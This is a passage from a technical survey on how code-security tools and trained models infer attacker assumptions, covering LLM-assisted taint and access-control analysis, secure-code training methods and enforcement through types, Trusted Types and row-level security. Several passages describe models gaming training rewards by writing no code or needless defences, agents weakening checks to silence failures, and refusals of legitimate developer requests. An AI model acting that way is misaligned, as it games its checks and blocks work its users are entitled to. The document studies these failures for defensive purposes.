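The researchers tested IRIS on CWE-Bench-Java, a set of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, covering path traversal, cross-site scripting and two kinds of injection. CodeQL found 27 with its own lists, while IRIS found 55 with GPT-4's labels for both sources and sinks. IRIS found 36 with only GPT-4's sources and 24 with only its sinks, so the two kinds of label depend heavily on each other. In August 2025, the IRIS project added 93 CVEs to the dataset.

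About 85% of the paths that IRIS reported in an average project did not pass through the known vulnerability, compared with 90% for CodeQL. Some of those paths may be real vulnerabilities that nobody had recorded. The researchers examined 50 random alarms by hand and found a potential attack in 27. Models newer than GPT-4 may label more accurately.

Labeling a value as a source means that somebody untrusted may control it. Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability can depend on that assumption, as it does for one of the four new vulnerabilities that IRIS found. In Alluxio, a data storage system, a function restores a database from a ZIP file, and malicious entry names in the file could make it write outside the intended folder. But the attacker needs permission to restore the database. A project that trusts everyone with that permission, as the Linux kernel's developers trust whoever mounts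 a disk, would call the same flaw an ordinary bug. With GPT-4's label, IRIS could find this path, but the label doesn't establish whether Alluxio's maintainers trust those users.

Later systems differ in how much of the work they give the model. *Less Is More* (2026) contrasts IRIS with QLCoder, in which the model writes complete CodeQL queries and succeeds on 53.4% of CWE-Bench-Java. Letting the agent compile and run queries without limit made its results worse because it overused the option. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes AdaTaint, which infers sources and sinks from a project's code, commit history and documentation, then checks them against facts about the program.

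Some inferences can be proved. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) have an agent describe how data flows through a library method, and a symbolic algorithm then checks that the description omits no flow. They tested 97 descriptions from six large Go projects and proved them sound for 93% of the methods covered. A proof is possible because the code determines how data flows, but it can't establish whether the person who supplied the data is trustworthy.

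### Extracting who may see what

Rules about access are harder to infer because they are scattered through an application as conditions and database filters. *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications* (Zhang, Bali and colleagues, 2024) describes Ote, a tool that collects these rules into one explicit policy. Ote runs each page of an application many times and records every condition the program tests and every database query it makes. After each run, a solver looks for inputs that would make the program take a different branch. When the runs are finished, Ote merges the records into a list of views, database queries that together define what a user may read.

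A view may refer to the identity that the login system has established, but never to a value in the request, because the caller chooses those. For `export_report`, once its query passes `customer_id` as data, a tool of this kind would produce one of two policies:

```sql
-- if the code compares customer_id with session.customer_id
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = MyCustomerId

-- if the code makes no comparison
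SELECT * FROM orders
```

The second line makes it obvious that any caller may read every order, which is much harder to see in the function itself.

Zhang and colleagues extracted policies for six pages in each of three open-source Ruby applications, taking at most five hours per application. They had written policies for two of the applications by hand a few years earlier.

| Application | Views in the extracted policy | Views in the handwritten policy |
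|---|---|---|
| diaspora, a social network | 134 | 66 |
| Autolab, for managing coursework | 144 | 37 |
| The Odin Project, for web development classes | 24 | None |

The comparison exposed mistakes in the handwritten policies. The Autolab policy let course assistants read five kinds of record in a disabled course, although the application lets only instructors read them. It also denied instructors some attachments from their own courses. The researchers had studied the applications closely, so a developer who writes a policy from memory may well do worse.

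The extracted policy can also be wrong, because it describes what the code does. Autolab is supposed to stop students from downloading earlier exam submissions, but none of the extracted views on submissions referred to exams. The researchers traced this to a bug they had introduced years before, when they gave a library the wrong column name. The exam check looked correct in the code but always returned false. Ote correctly reported that students could download the submissions, but someone who knew the intended rule had to recognise this as a bug.

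In diaspora, the code restricted access to user profiles more than intended. The extracted policy had 39 views that reveal a user's profile under various conditions, such as when the user has written a public post. The researchers understood most of a profile to be meant to be public, so they added four broader views, which made 36 of the 39 unnecessary. An agent that treated the original conditions as security rules would have preserved unintended restrictions.

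Zhang and colleagues think a capable coding agent could extract a policy directly from source code, but they want a reviewer to be able to trace each part of the policy to the code it came from. They also warn that reviewers may accept a plausible policy without enough scrutiny.

### Checking one page against its siblings

*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes FLINT, a system that uses a language model to find access-control bugs but doesn't let it decide that a page is safe. The model lists the stored objects that a request can reach and the checks meant to protect them. Ordinary software then verifies each check by tracing whose values it compares and confirming that it comes before the access on every path. FLINT counts an access as protected only if a check passes.

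A bug in a business-intelligence platform shows why a model's review isn't enough, since the language model read the code and found no flaw. Before deleting an access token, the platform checked whether the caller was allowed to delete it, but it filled in the caller's own identity as the token's owner. The check therefore approved everyone, and any user who knew a token's identifier could delete that token.

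FLINT also compares each page with others that handle the same type of object. It reports a page if at least two siblings have a stronger check that the page lacks and the model can identify the access that the check should protect. In the token example, the pages that list and replace tokens both fetched only the caller's own tokens. This rule requires much less evidence than Engler and colleagues' statistic, where two checked pages out of three give a z of about −1.3, which would rank the third page far down the list. FLINT can rely on less evidence because it has verified that the siblings' checks work and compares only pages that handle the same type of object.

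On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired pages, FLINT reported 85.2% of the vulnerable ones, while its underlying model, given the same code, reported 46.7%. FLINT also found 112 new vulnerabilities in open-source applications. But Yang and colleagues themselves supplied the assumptions about the attacker, who is typically a logged-in user with the lowest privileges, controls every value in a request, and may know the identifiers of other people's data. FLINT infers which checks an application uses against that attacker, but it doesn't infer whether the application's owner is concerned about that attacker.

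Systems that rely more on the model's judgment find fewer known bugs or report more doubtful findings. *ABSENTIA* (Arlindo L., 2026) uses agents to map an application's routes to the code behind them and infer who may act on what. In tests on 30 recent access-control vulnerabilities, it flagged the vulnerable version of 19, but also flagged the repaired version of two of those. A second model confirmed 51% of its findings. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) examined model-written patches for such bugs. The patches failed most often on the content of the access check, which suggests that the hardest part of a repair is reconstructing the intended policy.

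Translating an inferred rule into a formal policy can introduce further errors. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), models translated stated rules into a formal policy language. With direct prompting, 60% of the policies that should have depended on ownership omitted that condition and so allowed too much access. In *Reparo* (2026), one model writes a policy from evidence in the repository, and another uses the same evidence to list requests the policy should allow or deny. Testing the policy on these requests can expose an omitted condition. But if the repository never mentions that two customers are rivals, both models lack that fact, and the policy will probably pass.

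### What other records reveal

Code shows how a project behaves, while its other records sometimes show what the maintainers were worried about.

| Record | What it can reveal about attackers | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| API specification | Which values callers choose and which requests need a login | Which logged-in callers must not see which data |
| Documentation | Who is meant to use the software, and for what | Whether users are trusted with one another's data |
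| Security fix | An attack that the maintainers decided to stop | Attacks that nobody has reported |
| Issue discussion | The reason for a rule, such as rivalry between customers | Whether the writer spoke for the project, and whether the rule still holds |
| Rejected vulnerability report | A party or an action that the maintainers decided to trust | How far the decision extends, if they gave no reason |

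Researchers have worked most with documentation and fixes. When Li and colleagues gave the model a project's README file and function comments, it labelled sources more accurately. DocFlow (2024), which *Symmaries* (2025) cites, extracts source and sink lists from software documentation. These texts help most with understanding what a function does. Manuals describe normal users, so readers still have to imagine what a malicious user would do.

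A security fix is stronger evidence, because it shows the maintainers considered the old behaviour unacceptable. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes KNighter, which uses a model to turn a fix into a checker that searches the rest of the project for the same mistake. If a fix adds an ownership check to the page that displays invoices, a similar checker could look for other pages that display invoices without one. Inferring that orders need the check too would be a bigger step, because it depends on why invoices were confidential.

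Rejected vulnerability reports can show whom a project trusts, which code and fixes rarely record. For example, a maintainer may close a report with "administrators can already do this". *vEcho* (2026) criticises IRIS for learning nothing from confirmed vulnerabilities or false alarms. A system that did learn from them would need the reasons as well as the verdicts. Maintainers may reject one report because they trust the supposed attacker and another because the attack doesn't work. Only the first rejection is evidence of trust, but a label such as "not a vulnerability" could apply to both.

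### Why a missing check is ambiguous

There is a general argument that code alone can't reveal a project's adversary assumptions:

1. The code determines which requests a program carries out and which it refuses.
2. If the code doesn't restrict some party, the owner may have decided to trust that party, or nobody may have thought about it.
3. The code can be exactly the same in both cases.
4. A method that looks only at the code must give the same answer whenever the code is the same.

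So no such method can always tell trust from an oversight. Engler and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem. When a programmer calls a function without checking whether it failed, the programmer may believe that the function never needs the check, or only that this call doesn't. They could resolve this by comparing many calls, since a function that can fail in one place can probably fail in others. Trust varies more, because two companies can run identical software but have different rules for their staff.

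The argument rules out certainty, but a missing check can still be evidence. Take setting (b), where `export_report` runs inside an internal service that has already confirmed that the caller is an employee. Let O be an open policy, under which every employee may export every customer's orders, and R a restricted one, under which only the customer's account manager may. Let m be the probability that the function lacks the check even though the policy is R. If nobody would add the check under O, then

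$$\frac{P(O \mid \text{no check})}{P(R \mid \text{no check})} = \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{P(O)}{P(R)}$$

Suppose an open policy and a restricted one seemed equally likely beforehand, and developers who know about a restriction forget to enforce it 20% of the time. The missing check then makes the open policy five times as likely as the restricted one, which leaves a one-in-six chance that the function exposes orders it should protect. If the developers never considered that a colleague might be dishonest, they would almost always omit the check even if access should be restricted, so its absence is almost no evidence for either policy.

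More code doesn't necessarily help. Suppose five pages lack the check. If each omission would be a separate slip, the probability of all five under the restricted policy is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, and an open policy looks nearly certain. But if one shared oversight explains all five, they count as a single omission, and the odds are still five to one in favor of an open policy. Premise 2 concerns this kind of oversight, since a team that never thought of an attacker will leave out the check everywhere.

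### May every employee export every order?

Suppose a small firm and a bank run the same internal service. The firm's support desk needs access to every customer's orders, while the bank allows only one account manager to open each customer's file. An agent has to infer which policy applies.

Sibling code helps if some of it contains the restriction. If nine other pages check that the employee is the customer's account manager, an open policy is unlikely and the export page probably has a bug. It could still be a deliberate exception, for example because auditors export orders for the whole bank. If none of the siblings has the check, the agent can't rule out that the same oversight affects all of them. FLINT would probably report the page at both companies, because its verifier doesn't treat a check of the caller's role as proof that the caller may read a particular record, and at the small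 firm the report would be a false alarm.

Project documents may identify the company and the intended users. A description such as "Internal tool for the support desk" makes the open policy more likely, though whoever wrote it may have been thinking about which team would use the tool, not what each member may see. The bank's rule is probably in a compliance manual, which could settle the question, but the manual is unlikely to be in the repository and the programmers may not have read it.

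The project's history can reveal security rules that the current code doesn't. A commit that limited customer notes to account managers after an audit would show that the bank treats its own staff as possible attackers, so orders probably deserve the same protection. At the small firm, a rejected report with the comment "support needs to see all customers" would show that the access was intended, at least at the time. If the firm has since taken on a customer who insists on confidentiality, the old comment is misleading. A new project, or one where nobody has ever raised the issue, has no such history.

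The remaining evidence comes from other projects. A language model's training data includes many internal tools and banking systems, so a column called `account_manager_id` may raise its estimate that access is restricted by account manager, as it is at some banks. This changes the prior odds, P(O)/P(R), which can matter more than anything in the function itself. If nine out of ten comparable banks restrict access, the prior odds of an open policy are one to nine. The missing check favors an open policy by five to one, but the restricted policy is still more likely, at about 64%. However, small firms also record which employee manages which customer, often just to know who should answer the phone. An agent that relies on the column name would lock the support desk out of the orders it needs, so at these odds it should ask somebody at the company.

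## Can training give a model the right assumptions about attackers?

An agent that has to guess the bank's policy relies partly on what its model learned in training. Model developers can shape such guesses by training on secure code or by rewarding it. Such training has made models much more likely to add standard defences without a reminder, but it has not taught them which attackers a particular project needs to defend against, because the training examples and rewards rarely contain that information.

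### Learning from repaired code

SVEN, an early method, trains a small add-on and leaves the model unchanged. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, collected 803 pairs of functions from public projects, each pair made up of a vulnerable version and a fixed one. They used the pairs to train two prefixes, short sequences of numbers that are added to the model's internal state before it starts on the request. Each prefix is about 0.1% of the model's size. One steers the model toward secure code and the other toward vulnerable code.

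A fix usually changes only part of a function, and SVEN treats only the changed tokens as relevant to security. Let m_t be 1 if the fix changed the token x_t and 0 otherwise, and let c be the prefix in use. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, whose first part is

$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

The first part of the training objective makes each prefix more likely to produce its own version of the changed tokens. The second makes the opposite prefix less likely to produce them. The third penalises a prefix for moving the model's predictions on unchanged tokens away from the original ones, which protects the model's ability to write working code.

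With the secure prefix, the 2.7-billion-parameter model CodeGen wrote secure code 92.3% of the time, up from 59.1%. Its first-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

He, Vero and colleagues (2024) describe SafeCoder in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*. It adds such pairs to instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. They searched 145 million code changes on GitHub for likely security fixes and kept those where CodeQL reported a weakness before the change and none after it. This produced 465 new pairs, which they combined with SVEN's 803. SafeCoder raises the probability of the secure tokens and adds a penalty of −log(1 − P) for each vulnerable token, where P is the probability the model gives that token.

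After this training, about 90% of the code that six small models wrote was secure, compared with 59–70% after ordinary instruction tuning. HumanEval scores fell by one to three points. But on types of weakness missing from the training data, security changed by between −4.0 and +9.7 points across four models, so the models had mostly learned particular defences.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that small changes to the prompt, such as an altered comment, made SVEN and SafeCoder less secure. Such changes had barely affected SVEN's security in He and Vechev's earlier tests, but those tests used only one SQL injection task.

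### Preferences and analysers

Public security fixes are scarce, so *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) generates examples with the target model, the one to be trained. A second model rewrites ordinary programming requests to make a given CWE weakness likely in the answers. The target model answers these requests, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable answers. The target model then repairs them when given the weakness. Its ability to do so fits the evidence that prompts can draw out knowledge a model already has.

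Let x be the request, y⁺ the repaired code and y⁻ the vulnerable code. ProSec's loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where π is the probability the model gives to an answer, σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and β and γ are settings. The loss is small when the model clearly prefers the repaired code. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps length from deciding the comparison.

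The share of vulnerable code fell from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B. Scores on ordinary programming problems rose by two to five points.

However, a model trained only on these pairs may add defences everywhere. If a function that cleans up text appears only in the preferred answers, the model may use it even in a program that prints to its owner's screen. ProSec therefore adds pairs in which the normal code is preferred and the repaired code is rejected. These pairs use the original request, which wasn't designed to provoke a weakness. With only a tenth of the extra pairs, 5.9% of the code was vulnerable, but the model solved just 15.3% of ordinary problems. With seven-tenths, 25.6% was vulnerable and the model solved 45.1%.

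*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model on worked examples that mention the relevant security rule before the code, such as using the library's restricted loader to load a YAML file. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Amazon's analyser CodeGuru scores security, functional tests score ordinary programming tasks, and an AI judge penalises needless refusals.

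Models soon learned to earn the security reward by writing no code, so Liu and colleagues give the full reward only to answers that contain secure code. A refusal earns 0.8, and vulnerable code earns nothing.

They compared the methods on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rules only | PurpCode, both stages |
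|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser finds no weakness (CodeLMSec) | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| Works and is secure (CWEval, Python) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Works (HumanEval+) | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Answers harmless requests (XSTest) | 86.8 | 23.2 | 87.2 | 93.4 | 96.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised the analyser's score by almost 44 points without changing the share of code that was both functional and secure. The CWEval scores are all multiples of four, which suggests that the test had only about 25 tasks and could easily have missed a real improvement. SafeCoder's near-perfect first score came with many refusals and broken programs. The comparison may be unfair to SafeCoder, which was not designed for models that are already instruction-tuned.

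Other reward schemes are meant to be more precise. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) rewards the tokens that a teacher model identifies as a defence and penalises vulnerabilities in the program as a whole. A model could get more reward by adding unnecessary defences. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a learned detector and also rewards code whose length and structure stay close to what the model wrote before training. Rewarding this similarity discourages empty programs, but it could also discourage a fix that needs a different structure, such as passing the session to `export_report`.

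### Rewards from tests and attacks

A security test that runs the program gives more direct evidence than an analyser's warning. For SecureVibe, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B as a coding agent on 760 tasks with functional and security tests. They first trained it on examples of planning for hidden risks, writing secure code and writing security tests. Training it only to imitate secure solutions had made more of its code work but had not reliably made that code more secure.

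In the reinforcement learning stage, an attempt scores 1 if it passes both sets of tests and 0.5 if it passes only the functional ones. Failed attempts get negative scores. Training compares each attempt's score r_i with the others for the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts at `export_report` include the ownership check and pass every test, scoring 1, while the other six pass only the functional tests and score 0.5. The mean is 0.625, so the two secure attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 standard deviations and the others about −0.6, and training makes the check more likely. If all eight omit the check, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

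Wang and colleagues' alternative is useful in that case. A copy of the model receives a hint, such as the type of weakness or a description of the attack, and the model without the hint learns to match the copy's predictions. This builds the effect of a security prompt into the model. However, less of the model's code worked after this stage than before it, apparently because the hints drew too much attention to security.

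The best versions of SecureVibe raised the share of correct and secure programs by 6.9 points on BaxBench and by 11.5 points on SusVibes tasks with types of weakness absent from training. General programming improved too, by up to 4.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software tasks. The security gains carried over to new types of weakness better than SafeCoder's did, though the models and tests differ.

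A security test can also reject secure code, for example by accepting only the official fix. *AuraForge* (2026) generates and validates tests for training. Its tests produced 83% fewer false positives than human-written tests, so they accepted more of the secure alternatives. Qwen3.5-4B improved more with the generated tests than with human-written ones, gaining an average of 19.7 points in working code and 6.2 in secure code.

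*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) sets the security reward to 0 if an attack visibly breaks a security property and to 1 otherwise. A separate reward covers functional tests. To save computing time, an AI attacker writes the attacks only once, after reading the untrained model's solutions. The attacks therefore target the mistakes the model made before training and could miss new ones.

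### Training only the "security neurons"

*GoodVibe* (Thang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small part of a model on secure code and leaves the rest fixed. The method asks the model whether pieces of code are secure and measures how strongly each neuron, here meaning one dimension of a layer's internal representation, affects the error in its answers. It then selects the 50 most influential neurons in each layer, groups those that behave similarly, and trains them with one shared update per group.

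GoodVibe trains models on the 4,656 pairs of secure and insecure code in CyberNative, which BRACE also used. Across six models, the share of secure C++ code rose from about a third to 87.5%, and the share of secure Java code rose from under 60% to 76%. Average scores on reasoning and coding benchmarks fell by 1.03%. GoodVibe trains about 1.9 million parameters per model on average. Full training changes about nine billion, and it did about as well in C++ (86.3%) and better in Java (83.0%).

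These neurons help the model assess code, but they may not represent an attacker. A small AI judge used only the code to decide whether each program was secure, and the researchers excluded vulnerabilities that depend on the repository or on where the software runs. The code for `export_report` is the same in all three settings, so the judge would have no basis for different verdicts.

### How reliable are the labels?

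Training on repaired code relies on the old version being vulnerable and the new one being secure. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) checked 300 functions labelled as vulnerable in three popular datasets. Only 39–65% were vulnerable, depending on the dataset. Many of the others had changed only because of a fix elsewhere. For example, a repair to one function may require every function that calls it to pass an extra value. Some changes only tidied the code, and some commits did not fix a vulnerability.

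Some of SVEN's examples came from BigVul, one of the three datasets, but He and Vechev removed unrelated changes by hand. A version of SVEN trained on about 19 times as many uncurated pairs did worse on both security and functionality. SafeCoder automatically checks that a commit removed a weakness, but then treats the old and new versions of every function the commit changed as a vulnerable and secure pair. It considers only small commits, which reduces the number of unrelated changes but doesn't eliminate them.

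Correct labels can still lack essential information. All 151 functions that Risse and colleagues confirmed as vulnerable were vulnerable only because of something outside the function. In one from TensorFlow Lite, a division fails if the caller passes zero, so a reader has to know whether any caller can. For 82 of 90 functions labelled as secure, the researchers could construct a setting that made the function vulnerable. Most of the missing context was other code, so including more of the repository would often supply it. But the repository might not show who may call the program or whom the owner trusts.

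A model can score well on such data by relying on shortcuts. A simple classifier that saw only how often each word appeared reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published system had 0.96. On DiverseVul, another of the datasets, the classifier scored 0.11 and the best published system 0.48. If a learned reward relies on similar shortcuts, reinforcement learning may teach a model to write code that looks secure whether or not it is.

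### The attacker in the training data

The fixes, analysers and tests above mostly assume an attacker who controls a program's input and wants to misuse the program in a well-known way. That assumption is a sensible default for public websites, and it also follows from how researchers choose their examples. He and Vechev deliberately left out fixes that apply to only one project, such as a bounds check specific to the network tool tcpdump. This helped SVEN learn defences that work in many programs, but removed examples of project-specific rules.

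Suppose that, judging by the request alone, a project needs a certain check with probability q. Let M be the training penalty for omitting a check the project needs, and N the penalty for adding one it doesn't need. A model with no other information does best in training if it follows the rule

$$\text{add the check} \iff q \times M > (1-q) \times N$$

An analyser that looks only for weaknesses makes N zero, so the model should add the check whenever there is any chance that it matters. Functional tests make N larger, but only if they include the legitimate use that the check would block. For example, a test in which customers export their own orders won't reveal that support staff have lost access.

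Neither kind of reward teaches the model to take a stated threat model into account. If the same code earns the same reward whether or not the project trusts its administrators, training doesn't teach the model to distinguish the two cases. The model may still distinguish them because it has learned to follow instructions in general.

PurpCode's training could even make a model resist some assumptions that developers give it. In one example, a user requests a program that sends email and adds "Ensure security measures are not considered", and the model refuses. Refusing may prevent misuse, but the owner of a private command-line tool might write something similar to avoid needless checks. Liu and colleagues' test for needless refusals of programming requests uses only requests that state no security preference, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer explains why a check is unnecessary.

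A company could train a model on its own rules. SVEN's prefixes are small enough to swap, so each project could have its own. But few projects have hundreds of suitable training examples. And when a company's threat model changes, for example because it takes on its first pair of rival customers, it can edit a text file much sooner than it can retrain a prefix.

### The same task with different attackers

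No published experiment appears to train or test models on the same programming task under different stated threat models while counting both missing and needless checks. ProSec's reversed pairs come closest, because they teach a model that a defence can be wrong. But they change the programming request itself, so the model can learn which tasks usually need a defence without learning to use a statement about attackers.

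The three settings of `export_report` could serve as such an experiment. Every model would get the same request and the same repository, which includes a login module that identifies the caller. Only a short threat model would change. The internal service needs two versions of it, one for the small firm and one for the bank. The tests would check what the program does, so that any sound implementation could pass.

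| Request to the finished program | (a) Owner's tool | (b) Small firm | (b) Bank | (c) Rival customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export orders the caller is responsible for or owns | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Export another customer's orders | Works | Works | Refused | Refused |
| Use a template outside `templates/` | Works | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Export orders for a customer who doesn't exist | Any clear error | Any clear error | Any clear error | Same reply as for a rival |

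A program lacks a necessary check if it allows an action listed as forbidden in the table, and has an unnecessary or incorrect check if it blocks an action that should work. The two error rates should stay separate because exposing a rival's orders usually does more harm than blocking a template.

A model that always writes the strict version would have no missing checks and many needless ones. To measure whether it uses the threat model, the researchers could pair two settings that require opposite results, such as the small firm and the bank, and give credit only if the model gets both right. Suppose a model ignores the threat model and restricts access with probability p each time. It then gets both right with probability

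$$p(1-p) \leq \tfrac{1}{4}$$

A score well above 25% over many tasks would therefore show that the statement changed the code in the right direction. Testers could then give a low-scoring model the exact rule, such as "only the customer's account manager may export these orders". If the model still fails, it lacks the capability to write the check, but if it succeeds, it had failed to work out from the threat model that the bank needed one.

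The tasks would have to keep the model from relying on keywords. If "public" always meant strict checks and "internal" always meant loose ones, a model could pass without considering who the attackers are. Some tasks should therefore involve a public archive that anyone may read in full, or an internal payroll service where colleagues must not see one another's salaries. A version with no threat model would show what the model assumes by default, and the model should also get credit in that version for asking a relevant question.

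Researchers could use the same tests as a training reward, with penalties for both kinds of error. The model being trained would have to see the threat model. With SecureVibe's hints, only the copy sees the extra information, so a model trained that way on all four settings would learn a compromise between them. Someone who knows each owner's policy would also have to decide what the correct results are.

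## How can a stated assumption be turned into something a machine checks?

A written rule protects a program only if the agent reads it and applies it in the right place, and agents in Yu and colleagues' study often failed to use safeguards they had seen. A team can instead enforce the rule with a tool such as a compiler, database or test suite, so that breaking it causes a visible failure. Somebody still has to decide what the rule is, and the team has to watch for agents that remove a failure by weakening the check instead of fixing the code.

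### A type that only the permission check can create

In languages such as Rust, every value has a type, and the compiler rejects a program that passes a value of the wrong type to a function. The original `export_report` accepts the customer's ID as plain text, so any text will do. A Rust version can require an `AuthorizedCustomer` instead:

```rust
mod access {
    pub struct AuthorizedCustomer { id: String }  // `id` is private

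    pub fn authorize(session: &Session, requested: &str)
        -> Result<AuthorizedCustomer, NoSuchCustomer> {
        if session.customer_id == requested {
            Ok(AuthorizedCustomer { id: requested.to_string() })
        } else {
            Err(NoSuchCustomer)
        }
    }
}

fn export_report(template: &str, customer: &AuthorizedCustomer) -> Report
```

Only code inside the `access` module can fill in the private field, so every `AuthorizedCustomer` must have come from `authorize`. The compiler rejects both of these shortcuts:

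```rust
export_report(template, &request.customer_id);
// error E0308: mismatched types

export_report(template, &AuthorizedCustomer { id: request.customer_id });
// error E0451: field `id` is private
```

Many programmers know this design style from the essay *Parse, don't validate*. The type records that a particular check ran, but not whether the check is correct. The small firm and the bank could therefore share `export_report` and write different versions of `authorize`. If the bank's version compared the wrong values, the program would still compile.

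The method requires adding a few lines of code and changing every caller. It protects only functions that require the type, so the function that queries the orders table should require it too. The protection is weaker in Python, the language of the original function, because type checking is optional and any code can call a class's constructor.

An agent could also make the private field public. Rust's *Error code E0451*, the help page for the second error, begins its advice with "ensure that all the fields of the struct are public", which would remove the protection here. The team can prevent this by requiring a person's approval for changes to the `access` module, which is short and should rarely change.

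Compiler checks can also cover code that an agent writes and runs while it works. In *LACUNA* (2026), a snippet runs only if it compiles at the point in the program where the agent would use it. Optional compiler checks can restrict where information flows.

### Taint annotations and Trusted Types

A taint annotation marks a value as tainted, meaning that an attacker may control it, or marks a parameter as accepting only untainted values. A checking tool reports any tainted value that reaches such a parameter without passing through an approved sanitizer. For `export_report`, the team would express the assumption that attackers may control both values from the request by labeling them as tainted, and would require an untainted file name.

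Somebody has to supply the labels. An agent can silence a warning by declaring a value safe, so reviewers should look for new declarations of this kind. Basic taint checking also misses information that leaks through a program's decisions. For example, the reply "not your customer" contains no text from a rival's record, but it reveals that the rival has an account.

Trusted Types apply a similar idea in web browsers to protect against a form of cross-site scripting, an attack in which the attacker's text runs as code in another person's browser. W3C's *Trusted Types* (2024) counts over 60 sinks where this can happen. Reviewers and analysis tools often miss them because a line like `foo[bar] = aString` may or may not reach a sink, depending on values that exist only when the program runs.

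The browser therefore checks text when it is passed to a sink. According to MDN's *Trusted Types API*, a developer writes a policy, a set of functions that clean text and wrap it in a special object. The website then turns on enforcement with a setting it sends to the browser, after which passing plain text to a sink causes an error. The latest versions of all major browsers have supported this since February 2026.

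PortSwigger's *Google checks rise of DOM XSS with Trusted Types* reports that Google had found no DOM XSS vulnerabilities in the applications it had moved to Trusted Types since 2019. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear how many Google would otherwise have found. At the time, Google described the migration as still largely manual.

The browser can't check whether a policy cleans the text properly, so an agent could avoid the errors with a policy that returns its input unchanged. If the agent named that policy "default", the browser would apply it to all plain text, and the errors would disappear across the whole site. A website can limit this by listing the policy names it allows. Reviewers then need to watch only that list and the policies it names.

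### Access rules in the database

Row-level security is a database feature that decides which rows of a table each user can see. If the export service connects to the database under a separate account for each customer, two statements enforce the ownership rule:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (customer = current_user);
```

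PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that the database applies this condition to each row before any condition in the program's own query. Even the original `export_report`, with no ownership check and an injectable query, could then read only the caller's rows in this table. A request for a rival's orders and a request for a nonexistent customer would both return nothing, which also satisfies the rule about identical replies. The manual's example of managers who can see only the accounts that list them as manager is close to the bank's rule.

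If a developer turns on row-level security but forgets to write a policy, the result is safe because the database returns no rows. But if nobody turns it on, anyone with access to the table can see every row. Policies also don't apply to administrators or, by default, to the table's owner, so a service that connects as the owner gets no protection. The database's checks for duplicate identifiers ignore row-level security too, so someone who tries to register a name that is already taken may learn that a hidden customer exists.

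Only the table's owner can change the policies or turn them off. An agent whose database account doesn't own the table can't weaken them directly, but it can write a script that does and leave it for someone else to run.

Lovable, a service that builds web applications from users' descriptions, shows what can happen without these rules. Code in a visitor's browser queries a database hosted by the company Supabase, so the database has to enforce access itself. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a script that Palmer and a colleague wrote in March 2025 to open the home pages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. The script recorded each page's database requests and changed them to ask for all the data. It found 303 addresses with inadequate protection, in 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

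The script looked only at home pages, so it may have missed other exposed data. In May, Palmer removed the header identifying the user from a request, gained full access to one site's data, and added a record marked as paid. Palmer works for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Palmer suspects that many of these customers did not fully understand row-level security.

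Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025, but Palmer says it checked only whether a policy existed. A policy of `USING (true)`, which makes every row visible, would pass such a check.

Supabase's defaults had also made the omission easy, because the internet-facing interface could reach a new table as soon as it existed. Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) explains that this default dates from a time when a person reviewed each new table, whereas agents now create tables that nobody reviews. Under the new default, which Supabase began introducing in May 2026, the interface can reach a new table only after somebody explicitly grants access.

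When a program lacks this access, the error message includes the command that would grant it, so an agent can fix the problem. But the example in the announcement grants access to `anon`, the role for visitors who haven't logged in. An agent that runs such a command without setting up row-level security would expose the table to the public. Supabase advises developers to treat the grant, row-level security and its policies as a unit.

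### Turning attackers' abilities into tests

The export service's threat model lists what attackers can do, and each ability can become a test that sends a hostile request to the finished program.

| Attackers can | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose `customer_id` | Log in as one customer and request another's orders | Same reply as for a customer who doesn't exist |
| Choose `template` | Request `../config/database.ini` | No contents from that file |
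| Put any characters in a value | Include a quotation mark that would rewrite the query | No other customer's orders |
| Send many requests | Exceed the export limit by one | Refusal |

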